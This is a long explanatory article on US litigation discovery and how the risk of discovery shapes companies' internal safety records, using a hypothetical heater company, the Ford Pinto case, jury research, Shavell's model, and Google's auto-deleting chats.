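# Discovery exposure and internal safety documentation at technology companies

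## How a company's internal documents become evidence

Discovery is the stage of a United States lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal records on request. Its modern form dates from 1938, when the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) that before these rules, the parties learned about each other's cases mainly from the pleadings (the formal statements of claim and defence), and inquiry into the facts before trial was narrow and often cumbersome. Under the new rules, a party could no longer withhold its files by accusing the other side of a "fishing expedition". The Court's reason was that proper litigation depends on "mutual knowledge of all the relevant facts".

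When an injured person sues a manufacturer, the manufacturer has most of the relevant information. Emails, test reports and chat messages that employees wrote for one another can therefore end up in front of a jury, and an employee's written warning about a product can become evidence against the company. Discovery exposure is the risk that an opponent will obtain a company's internal records and use them against it.

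In the 1970s the lawyer Ron Motley was losing asbestos cases for sick workers because juries believed that manufacturers had only recently learned of the danger. In 1978 he found a lead to a carton of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson, a former president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. Among them was a 1935 letter to a lawyer at another company: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*, a reprint of a 2019 Reuters investigation, credits the papers with setting off congressional hearings, new workplace rules and a run of victories for workers. The industry's victim trusts have since paid out more than $30 billion.

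Few other countries give private litigants as much power to obtain a company's documents as the United States does. In *Litigation Discovery and Corporate Governance*, Gorga and Halberstam (2014) found no equivalent to American discovery in civil law countries, and dramatic differences even in common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's. Discovery exposure is therefore mainly an American problem, though foreign companies face it when they are sued in American courts.

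### From a warning to a document request

In March, an engineer at an imaginary company that sells app-controlled electric heaters emails her manager. She warns that "somebody is going to lose a house" because the app's remote-start feature can switch on a heater after a curtain has fallen against it. She reports that two test units scorched the fabric.

On that day nobody has sued, and the email is an ordinary business record. Unless a regulation requires the company to keep it, the mail system may delete it on the schedule the company has set.

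In October a fire destroys a customer's home, in November her lawyer writes to the company blaming the heater, and in January she files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The company's duty to preserve evidence usually starts before the complaint, and many courts place it at the point where litigation becomes reasonably foreseeable. The drafters' note to the current rule on lost data, in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, directs judges to consider how far the party was on notice that a lawsuit was likely, and warns them against hindsight. The November letter would surely trigger the duty, and news of the fire might. The engineer's prediction in March probably would not, though the customer's lawyer could argue that it did.

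Once the duty exists, the company's lawyers issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting records. The 2006 committee note in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* describes intervening in a computer system's routine deletion as one aspect of a hold. A hold also includes notices telling particular employees what to keep. Courts may treat those notices as confidential legal advice, but a company can lose that protection by relying on them. The law firm Sidley summarises a 2023 ruling in which Judge Amit Mehta held that Google's hold notices were privileged. He still ordered Google to produce the passages about chat messages, because it had cited those instructions when defending itself over deleted chats.

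The customer's lawyers can request the March email without knowing that it exists. If the complaint survives any early motion to dismiss, they can serve a request under Rule 34 that describes a category of records with "reasonable particularity," such as all documents about overheating or ignition in the remote-start feature. The company then has 30 days to answer in writing. It can object, but it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. A lawyer must sign the response to certify, after reasonable inquiry, that it complies with the rules and serves no improper purpose. The customer's lawyers can also use other tools, notably the deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial.

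The limits on such a request are fairly loose. Under Rule 26(b)(1), which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces in its current form, a party may obtain any "nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Proportionality depends on the stakes, the cost of the search, each side's resources and each side's access to the information. A company may be able to avoid searching every employee's mailbox on this ground, but it would be unlikely to avoid searching that of the engineer who tested the feature. According to the drafters' note, where one party holds nearly all the information, the burden "properly" falls more heavily on that party.

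### What the company may withhold

Before anything leaves the building, the company's lawyers review what the search has turned up and look for two kinds of protection.

Attorney-client privilege lets a party withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. For companies, the leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). After the drug maker Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had made questionable payments to officials, its general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed dozens of employees. The tax authorities then demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to the "control group", the senior people who would act on the legal advice, because it feared that a wider privilege would create too broad a "zone of silence" and encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts.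 The Supreme Court rejected that test because middle-level and lower-level employees can create legal problems for a company and often hold the information its lawyers need. Excluding them from the privilege would discourage them from sharing it.

After *Upjohn*, privilege depends on whom the engineer wrote to and why, not on her rank. Her March email to a manager was about a product, and it neither included a lawyer nor asked for legal advice, so the company has to produce it. Forwarding it to the legal department afterwards does not change that.

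Under *Upjohn*, the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". Lawyers sometimes stretch this distinction too far. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) gives the example of a former deputy sheriff who mistakenly relied on it to seek a county lawyer's notes of an investigation into her own claim. If the heater engineer later describes the two scorched test units to the company's lawyer, the customer's side cannot demand to know what she told the lawyer, but they can still ask her under oath what happened to the units and obtain the test logs.

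Rule 26(b)(3) separately protects work product, which is material prepared for litigation by a lawyer or by someone else working for the party, such as a consultant or insurer. A court can order disclosure if the other side shows substantial need and cannot get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, but it must still guard the lawyers' own opinions and theories. The phrase "work product" comes from the Third Circuit's decision in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1945), which the Supreme Court went on to review. The justices reasoned that if opponents could have a lawyer's papers on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". That is an early judicial statement of what people now call chilling, which means writing, studying or saying less for fear of how someone could use the record. The Court was making a prediction about lawyers' files and offered no measurement.

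The March email is not work product, because the engineer wrote it to get a feature fixed, months before any dispute. If the company's lawyers commission an analysis of the burnt heater in December, that analysis is very likely work product.

### Emails that mix law and business

Now suppose the manager forwarded the warning to an in-house lawyer instead of just filing it. He copied the heads of product and marketing and asked whether the company had to tell regulators, whether a line in the manual would be enough, and whether a fix could wait until after the winter sales season. The lawyer answered all three questions in one message.

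Messages involving in-house lawyers cause much of the fighting over privilege, because these lawyers also give business advice and only their legal advice is protected. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, presiding over several states' case against Meta, stated the rule from the bench in August 2026: "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk." Labeling an email "privileged" does not settle the matter either, because a judge has to determine what the message was for.

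Most federal appeals courts that have addressed the question use some version of the primary purpose test, under which a judge decides whether a communication mainly sought legal advice or business advice. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, adopted the test in *In re Grand Jury* (2022), a dispute over tax advice. The company and law firm in that case had asked for the broader test that courts apply to work product, which protects a document if someone created it because of expected litigation and would not have created it in similar form otherwise. The court refused, reasoning that work product protection exists to keep opponents out of a litigator's preparations, while attorney-client privilege exists to encourage candour with lawyers on any legal matter. It also feared that the broader test would give companies an incentive to "add layers of lawyers to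 every business decision".

Courts have not settled whether legal advice must be *the* primary purpose of a communication, or only *a* primary purpose, for attorney-client privilege to protect it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., chose the second reading in 2014, in a case about a company's internal investigation. It thought finding one dominant motive was often impossible, because a company may investigate itself both to get legal advice and to satisfy its regulators. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in that reading but thought the choice would matter only in truly close cases. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit's case, then dismissed it in 2023 without deciding the question. A commentary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, described the justices at oral argument as apparently worried that companies would abuse the looser reading. State courts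 add further variation; California's, for example, apply a different standard from the federal courts there. The Supreme Court warned in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all", and the privilege remains quite uncertain for emails that mix legal and other purposes.

In the heater case, the company will probably hand over the chain with the legal answer blacked out and fight over the rest. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), it must expressly claim protection for whatever it withholds and describe each item well enough for the other side to assess the claim without seeing the contents. Parties usually do this with a privilege log, a list of withheld documents with the reason for each, though Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes that the federal rules do not mandate one. Since 1 December 2025, amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2025)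 sent to Congress have required the parties to discuss the timing and method of these claims when they plan discovery.

An entry in the privilege log might give the date, the names and the words "email requesting legal advice on reporting duties". If the customer's lawyers doubt that the email is privileged, they can ask the judge to rule, and the judge may read it privately. They can also argue for an exception, for instance that the client sought the advice to further a crime or fraud. If the company hands over a privileged email by accident, it can notify the recipients, who must then return, set aside or destroy it and may not use it until the judge decides.

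### Who gets to see it

Producing the email gives it to the customer's lawyers but does not make it public. Under Rule 26(c), a judge may issue a protective order for good cause, restricting what the recipients do with discovery material, for example to guard trade secrets or to spare a party "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression". In large cases these orders are often very broad. Reuters counted 45 major product cases in which the order let the parties mark almost any document confidential.

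Sealing, which hides material filed with the court, is a separate step with a stricter standard, because court filings are presumptively public. Judge Richard Story, speaking for the federal judiciary before Congress in 2019, said that a judge who seals a record must set out specific findings, even if nobody objects. Reuters found that judges had sealed health and safety information in about half of 115 of the largest mass torts of the previous twenty years, mostly without the required explanation, and that litigants routinely cited the protective order as the reason for sealing. Story did not dispute the findings. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which proposes changes to the federal rules, has since decided against stating in the rules that a protective order does not by itself justify sealing, because it believes courts widely understand the difference. That is compatible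 with the Reuters findings, since judges with crowded dockets may know the standard and still not apply it.

Motley found the asbestos papers through an evidence log in an open court file. Since 2000, lawyers have filed discovery material only when they use it in the proceeding, so today that log would probably stay in a law firm's office. Defenders of confidentiality argue that company files are private property and that unproven allegations do real damage. Confidentiality also affects how companies behave. A protective order considerably reassures a company that fears headlines, but it does little for one that fears the verdict, because a plaintiff's lawyers can still show the jury its internal emails.

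At trial, the email supports the claim that the heater was dangerous and also shows that somebody at the company knew, and when. That can lead to punitive damages, which courts add as punishment and which usually require proof that the defendant knew of the danger or was reckless about it. Most product cases settle before trial, and in those the email raises the settlement amount.

### When the email has gone

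Spoliation is the destruction or alteration of evidence that someone should have preserved. In federal court, Rule 37(e) sets the consequences for losing electronic records. The judge must first find that the company had a duty to keep the record, that it lost the record by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and that further discovery cannot restore or replace it. If a copy of a deleted message survives in a manager's mailbox, for example, the court cannot penalize the company under this rule.

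If nothing survives, the judge's options depend on harm and intent. If the judge finds that the loss has harmed the customer's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss to the jury. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the customer of the information before presuming that the email was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, or entering judgment against the company. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that several federal appeals courts had previously allowed that presumption for mere negligence. The 2015 amendment ended this for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence. Its drafters reasoned that a careless loss does not show which side the record would have helped.

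Much therefore depends on when and why the message was deleted. If the heater company deletes all mail after six months, the warning disappears in September, before the fire, and the rule does not apply. If it deletes mail after a year and nobody suspends deletion when the November letter arrives, the company has probably failed to take reasonable steps and faces curative measures. If the manager erases the message by hand in the week of the complaint, the severe sanctions become possible. The rule does not cover an email that the engineer decided not to write.

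### Three responses

Companies that understand their discovery exposure can respond in at least three ways. They can train staff to write less, or set messages to delete themselves. They can route risk analysis through lawyers so that more of it qualifies, or appears to qualify, for legal privilege. They can also restrict what their researchers study, or edit what the researchers report.

Companies can have legitimate reasons to discourage speculation in writing, involve lawyers, and remove claims from research. Engineers do speculate in emails, and a jury may mistake a guess such as "somebody is going to lose a house" for a finding. A firm that may have to notify regulators needs legal advice. A research manager may remove a claim because the data do not support it.

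From outside, though, ordinary care with words, concealment and the loss of safety knowledge can look alike. If the heater company's files contain no warning about curtains, perhaps nobody noticed the hazard, or perhaps the engineer phoned her manager about it and he had it fixed. Or perhaps he told her to drop it and the feature shipped, leaving the people who redesigned the app two years later no way to learn what had happened to the test units. The log entry for a withheld email is no more helpful, since "requesting legal advice" fits a real legal question and a lawyer copied in to shield the email from disclosure equally well.

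The threat of discovery may not only push companies towards silence. Gorga and Halberstam argue that it led American companies to keep better records and monitor themselves more closely. Their evidence comes from corporate governance and shareholder lawsuits, where a board may need a paper trail to show that it did its job. An engineer with a worrying test result is in a rather different position.

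## Why a company might prefer not to know or not to write

The customer whose house burned down could win her case even if nobody at the heater company had ever suspected a problem with curtains. For many defective products, American courts apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, the other main rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under either rule, the customer can recover compensatory damages, which cover her losses. The engineer's March email matters most for punitive damages, which she can claim in addition.

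To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, according to Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages*. In a 1979 case about a drunk driver, the California Supreme Court held that malice can consist of a conscious disregard of probable danger, even without a wish to hurt anyone. If the company reads the engineer's email and does nothing about the heater, the email is evidence of that disregard.

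A company can avoid that position by making the repair or by never running the test. It can also run the test but write little down, which makes its knowledge harder to prove.

### The Pinto case

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, which the California Court of Appeal upheld in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Gray's family received $559,680 on a claim that went to the jury on strict liability alone, without punitive damages.

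The punitive award depended on what Ford's managers knew. In Ford's own crash tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour had punctured the Pinto's fuel tank, and Ford expected a federal standard that would forbid significant leakage at 20. According to the opinion, a shield for the tank would have cost $2.35, and a package of changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The car that struck Gray had braked to between 28 and 37. Harley Copp, the former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and the available fixes but went ahead with production to save money. In April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car, managers met to discuss a report on how much the company would save by delaying even minimal fixes.

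The California Court of Appeal read the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side, here the plaintiffs, as courts usually do after a jury verdict, so its account is broadly their version of events. The court upheld the award and condemned Ford for weighing lives and limbs against profits.

The "Pinto memo" is a cost-benefit analysis, *Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*, that Ford staff prepared in 1973 for the federal car-safety regulator as part of Ford's case against a proposed standard. It dealt with fires after cars roll over, and it is not the document most people who have heard of the memo have in mind. It estimated that an $11 change to 12.5 million cars and light trucks would cost $137 million and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and some vehicle losses, together valued at $49.5 million. The value of about $200,000 per death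 came from the regulator's own work.

The memo covered the whole industry's vehicles, not just the Pinto. It did not concern rear-end collisions or estimate what Ford might pay in lawsuits, and it cannot have guided the design of a car that Ford built in 1971. But the popular version has persisted. *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Robert MacCoun's reply to the research described below, refers to Ford's decision against an "eleven dollar safety alteration in each Ford Pinto."

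None of this clears Ford, since the April 1971 report did put a dollar figure on delay. But the mix-up could reasonably alarm a company lawyer, because the public took an analysis that Ford had sent to a regulator as proof that the company had put a price on its customers' lives.

### Do juries punish the analysis itself?

Two verdicts in the late 1990s made this worry more widespread. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In the other case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy after the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a stronger latch, which would have cost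 $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle, but concluded that the existing one posed no significant risk. A federal appeals court threw out the award in 2001.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) suspected that jurors were punishing companies simply for weighing safety against cost. He thought jurors in a case like Chrysler's compare a cost of 50 cents per vehicle with one child's death, without multiplying the cost by the number of vehicles or the death by its probability. To test this, he gave almost 500 jury-eligible people written cases about dangerous products. The cases varied in whether the company had analysed the risk and the cost of reducing it, and in how much value it had placed on safety.

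The people who read about a company with a systematic analysis chose punitive damages more often, even when the analysis was sound and of the kind that government regulators use. They also awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand. Jurors have little idea what a fitting punishment would be, and a company that values a life at several million dollars gives them a large figure to start from. A more protective company could therefore face a larger award than a less protective one.

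Viscusi thinks this is the opposite of what the law intends. On the usual economic account, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. A correct analysis showing that the fix is not worth its cost should therefore defeat a negligence claim, and even more clearly a claim for punitive damages.

In two further experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the severity depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. The jurors also did not follow model instructions meant to correct the problem. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that state judges were less prone to errors about risk than the lay sample and less inclined to demand zero risk.

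These answers come from survey respondents who had not sat through a trial or heard defence witnesses. One of the main findings of *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide*, the book that collects this research, is that mock jurors' awards became larger and more variable when they decided together, according to Neal Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* *Punitive Damages* is contested. Neil Vidmar of Duke Law School wrote an article responding to what he called its "tort reform claims", meaning arguments for limiting lawsuits. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on the book and related studies because Exxon had paid for part of the research.

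The experiments also tested only jurors, so they provide no direct evidence of how companies respond. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) attributes General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety before its 2014 ignition-switch recall to the courts' hostility to risk analysis. Mock-juror data cannot establish this causal claim about one company.

### Shavell's model

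A company has to decide whether to look for a danger before it knows whether one exists. Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) shows when the law gives it a reason to look.

The model builds on a simpler one in which the company already knows the risk. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) illustrates the simpler model with an accident that would cause a loss of 100. With no precautions, the chance of the accident is 15%. Spending 3 on care lowers it to 10%, and spending 6 lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so the best choice for society is to spend 3. A company under strict liability pays for both the care and the losses, so it also spends 3. With no liability, it would spend nothing.

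A company may not know how much harm an accident would do. If it spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is *p(x)*, the harm is *h*, and the expected cost is *x + p(x)h*. If the company learns *h* beforehand, it can choose a different *x* for a safe product than for a dangerous one; otherwise it has to choose a single *x* for the average. The value of the information is the saving from matching care to harm, and a study that reveals *h* is worth doing if this saving exceeds its price. Under strict liability all of these costs fall on the company, so a company that cares only about expected cost commissions the study exactly when society would want it to.

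Under negligence, the answer depends on what courts count as carelessness, and Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) set out the variants in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. If a court treats failing to learn about a risk as negligent in itself, the company again makes the right choice. If the court demands the care an informed company would have taken, ignorance is risky because the company may fall short without realising it. The incentive to study the risk can then even be too strong, since a company that meets the standard escapes liability and leaves victims to bear any remaining losses.

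A company can have a reason to stay ignorant when the court judges it only on what it actually knew. An ignorant company that takes the care suited to an average risk owes nothing, even if the product turns out to be dangerous. Learning the truth can raise its spending on care without reducing its liability, which was already zero. In this version of the model, ignorance is cheaper whenever the care suited to the average risk costs less than the average cost of care tailored to the actual risk.

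In American negligence law, liability usually depends on what a company knew *or should have known*, so a company can be liable for a risk it was unaware of. Punitive damages, which companies fear most, depend on actual awareness or recklessness, so ignorance does more to reduce them than other damages.

Insurance can further weaken a company's incentive to investigate its products. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider companies that dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. A company that investigates may learn that it is high-risk and face higher costs from then on, while one that stays ignorant can insure at the average price. In their model, this can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability, unless insurers charge every company the same premium and refund the extra cost of care to those that find a danger and deal with it.

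### A worked example

An example with invented figures for the heater company shows how the record itself affects the company's calculation. The remote-start feature has a 10% chance of having a defect that will do $50 million of harm if nobody fixes it. A $1 million study is certain to find any defect, and a $20 million repair is certain to fix it. The company faces strict liability and wants only to keep its expected cost low.

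Without a study, the company expects to pay 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. With one, it pays $1 million for the study and has a 10% chance of a $20 million repair, for an expected total of $3 million, so it does the study.

If a court would judge a company only on what it knew, the company can have a reason not to study a risk, even apart from any damaging documents the study might produce. Without the study, spending $20 million to avoid an expected $5 million of harm would be unreasonable, so the company is not negligent and owes nothing. It therefore skips the study, which would cost $3 million, and its customers bear the expected harm.

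Discovery can reverse the company's choice under strict liability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the study leaves an alarming sentence in the files, such as "somebody is going to lose a house," and that the sentence is worth $10 million to later plaintiffs. That raises the expected cost of studying by $3 million, to $6 million, so the company now does better not to study. The study would still be better for society, because the $10 million is mostly a transfer from the company to plaintiffs.

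Finally, suppose a company that never tested its heaters faces an expected penalty of $2 million, perhaps from a regulator or from a jury that considers the omission careless. Not testing now costs $7 million, so the company tests the heaters after all.

| Expected cost to the company ($ million) | Strict liability only | Plus the alarming sentence | Plus a penalty for not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
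| No study | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Study, and repair if needed | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The result in the middle column depends heavily on the assumption that the sentence costs the company money whether or not the heater is defective, and even after a repair. That could happen if fires with other causes led to lawsuits, or if homes burned before the repair reached them. If the sentence did damage only where the study had found a real defect, its expected cost would fall to $0.3 million and the study would still be the much cheaper choice. Even under the original assumption, the company prefers not to know only if the chance of an alarming sentence exceeds 20%.

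The example also assumes that the company pays for all the harm it does, but many injured people never sue. If the company expected to pay for only half of the harm, not studying would cost it $2.5 million and studying $3 million, so it would skip the study even if there were no risk of producing an alarming sentence. A missing study is therefore weak evidence that a company feared discovery.

Remedies can target different figures in the table. Proposals to make candid safety analysis privileged aim to reduce the $3 million that the sentence adds. Laws that require companies to test and document, as some now do for AI developers, aim to raise the cost of not looking.

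### When a warning forces action

*The 6D effect*, a 2023 post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who work on AI safety, argues that the same email can also work in the public's favour. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Once the heater engineer has put her warning in writing, her manager knows that if a house burns down, a jury may see that he read it. Ignoring the hazard is now riskier for him and the company, so the safest course is to look into the warning and keep a record of doing so.

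On this view, a single email acts like the penalty in the last column of the table. The post suggests that such an email is most powerful when it comes from the company's own staff. It advises people in risky industries to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and urges safety-focused companies, including AI developers, to adopt explicit policies of documenting these discussions.

The cases cited in support are weaker than the argument itself. In *Grimshaw*, written evidence of the danger did help to make Ford pay, but Ford's managers had the crash results and the report on deferral in 1971 and sold the car anyway. They might have acted differently after seeing a $125 million verdict, and the argument needs roughly that to be true of managers today. The post also cites *Hardwick v. 3M*, a lawsuit over long-lasting industrial chemicals. A federal appeals court ordered its dismissal in November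 2023 because the plaintiff could not trace the chemicals in his blood to the companies he had sued, although the post implies that the case ended in a final ruling against 3M.

One of several objections in the post's comments came from an engineer of train systems, who argued that the effect produces too much caution, and of the wrong kind. Any system can be made safer by spending more, the engineer wrote, but an email rejecting a safety measure as too expensive for the one life it might save would look terrible in court. The engineer cited an automatic braking system that cost the industry a fortune to save perhaps one life a year, and train horns that became louder for everyone living near the tracks after somebody pointed out in an email that drivers could sound them below the legal volume. The braking example is doubtful, because Congress required that system by law in 2008. The horn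 example is closer to what Viscusi's experiments would predict, which is that a company chooses the option easiest to defend to a jury.

Another commenter doubted that a written record adds much, since an engineer willing to defy company policy to create one would presumably also be willing to testify. The commenter added that a company that discourages written records can hardly attack the testimony for lacking one. Copp's testimony in Grimshaw gives this some support, although crash tests and reports corroborated it. Others replied that managers will simply not remember the conversation, that one employee's word counts for little against several colleagues', and that whistleblowers keep copies of their emails for good reason. One suggested compromise was a private diary kept at the time of the warning, though it would be weaker evidence than an email with the manager's name on it.

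Several people defended the companies by pointing to the cost of litigation. Showing that a damning-looking concern was harmless may take millions in legal fees, so a company with a good defence may still pay to settle. A thread full of engineers' guesses lengthens a lawsuit whether or not any guess was right.

Documenting a risk could also endanger the employee's job. The post suggests that an employee who faces retaliation for doing so may have legal recourse. But one commenter who looked into it found no law protecting people who break a company's email policy, and another thought an employer could present the firing as ordinary enforcement of a sensible rule.

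One of the sceptics described a milder version from a previous job. The commenter had proposed in writing to copy an entire public database of internet domain registrations against the registrars' terms of use, arguing that the registrars were themselves breaking rules by refusing to sell it. The legal department did not dispute the reasoning. It asked the engineer to keep the idea off discoverable channels because proving the point in court would cost money. The commenter was not formally punished, but came away believing that colleagues now saw them as less reliable and that their chances of promotion had suffered.

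## Training staff to write less and messages that delete themselves

The legal department that asked its engineer to keep an idea off discoverable channels was giving a blunt version of common advice. Company lawyers tell employees to write down facts and leave out guesses, to avoid words with a legal meaning such as "defect", and to phone colleagues about delicate subjects. Many also tell employees to imagine a stranger reading the message aloud years from now.

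General Motors gave much of this advice to engineers who worked on car interiors, in a training session on 31 January 2008. The slides are public as an exhibit to the *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. GM told the engineers to "write smart", to be "factual, not fantastic", and to ask themselves how they would react if a newspaper printed their words. It also told them to make sure somebody dealt with every product risk they identified.

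There is a decent case for this kind of training. GM reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars and judged that 34% contained opinions or other inappropriate language. Its examples of helpful comments included a report that the windscreen wipers repeatedly ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes. Its unhelpful examples included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen", which gives an engineer nothing to look for and would mostly help a plaintiff's lawyer.

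The heater engineer could have followed the advice too. She might have written that two test units scorched curtain fabric after a remote start, and that in a customer's home there might be nobody in the room to notice. That would have been more useful to a designer than "somebody is going to lose a house", and hardly less damaging in court. But her original sentence also included her judgement of how bad the outcome could be, which a manager needs when deciding which of many reports to read first.

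GM's slides also discouraged such comments. One "unhelpful" example came from a driver who believed the wheels were "too soft and weak" and could cause a serious problem. The driver was giving an opinion, but identified a part, a suspected weakness and a possible consequence.

Another slide, headed "State only the Facts", discussed a memo from a different carmaker, DaimlerChrysler. A federal regulator had wanted a survey to find out why some of the company's vehicles were slipping from park into reverse. In 1999 a senior manager in the company's safety office listed the risks of the survey, including that it could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored." The plaintiff's lawyers later showed the memo to a jury. Better wording would not have fixed the memo, because the manager had written down a reason for not investigating. An engineer who learned from this example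 might leave such a reason out of the next memo and still not do the survey.

### Google's chats

In 2008 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo warning them against putting frank ideas into documents that opponents might use against the company. He announced in the same memo that Google would keep certain chats for less time, according to Edelman's *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, a critic's guide to the court filings. The Justice Department later described Google's "stated goal" as keeping sensitive communications from being "discovered by an adversary and used against" it, in a passage quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*.

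Employees could change how long Google kept a chat by using a "history" button. With history on, Google generally kept messages for between 30 days and 18 months, according to the Justice Department's request for sanctions in its case over Google's search business. With history off, Google deleted them after 24 hours. History was off by default in one-to-one chats, and turning it on partway through did not save earlier messages in the same thread. Google first put its chat policy in a separate document in November 2020, a few weeks after the government sued.

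Google told staff in training material that chat was "better than email" because the company did not retain it in the same way, Edelman reports. In another part of the training, "Communicate with Care", Google encouraged staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails.

The Justice Department's *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023) quotes several surviving employee chats about the setting. A strategy manager for Android, Google's phone software, wrote that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements, which were among the contracts at the centre of the case, "all day" with history off. She knew that she was under several litigation holds. A finance director complained that the government's lawsuit was making content "very sensitive to share via email these days." Another employee wanted history off "so that we can speak (more) freely." Sundar Pichai, the chief executive,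 asked for history to be turned off in a group chat, and he later testified that he knew such messages disappeared after a day even under a hold.

The phrase about speaking freely complicates the usual account of chilling, because the people in these chats were not holding back and may well have been franker than they would have been by email. But their messages deleted themselves, so a colleague who joined the project a month later would have found nothing to read.

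### Google's defence and three rulings

Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps. Its hold notices told employees not to use chat to discuss subjects the hold covered and to save the messages if they did, according to Sidley. The company had also decided that history-off chats were less likely to contain anything substantive. In the lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over Google's app store, Google's lawyers pointed out that Rule 37(e) "does not call for perfection". Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes filings in which they said the plaintiffs had shown no harm, since Google had handed over a huge body of contracts, emails and strategy papers.

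In the search case, Google also argued that the government had complained too late, citing letters it had sent to Texas investigators and the public help pages for its chat product. The government replied that Google had told it in 2019 that a legal hold suspended automatic deletion, and had not disclosed the whole policy until January 2023. The Justice Department said Google had kept deleting chats for nearly four years after it should have expected a lawsuit, including the chats of all 129 employees whose records the parties had selected for the case.

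In February 2023, shortly before the government filed its motion, Google began preserving all chats of employees under a litigation hold. The speed of the change suggests that saving the chats was never technically difficult.

Judge James Donato, who heard the Epic case in San Francisco, ruled first, in March 2023. He found that Google had fallen "strikingly short" of its duty to preserve evidence, Legal Dive reported. He objected mainly that Google had let each employee who received a hold notice decide what to keep. He ordered Google to pay attorneys' fees. He also settled on a "permissive adverse inference instruction" (quoted in Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*). It allowed but did not require jurors to conclude that the lost chats would have hurt Google. Even that mild instruction requires a finding of intent, and Donato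 described the failure as intentional. The jury found against Google in December 2023. Seven months later, an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) restated the finding that Google had "willfully failed" to preserve relevant chats.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the search case that Google had broken antitrust law. He also found that it had been deleting employees' chats after 24 hours since 2008, but he imposed no sanction for this. *Antitrust Sanctions* (Herrold and Jacobs, 2024) explains that he imposed none because the government had proved its case without the missing messages and Google's intent did not matter to the monopoly claims. He warned that a company which leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril", and that Google might not avoid sanctions next time.

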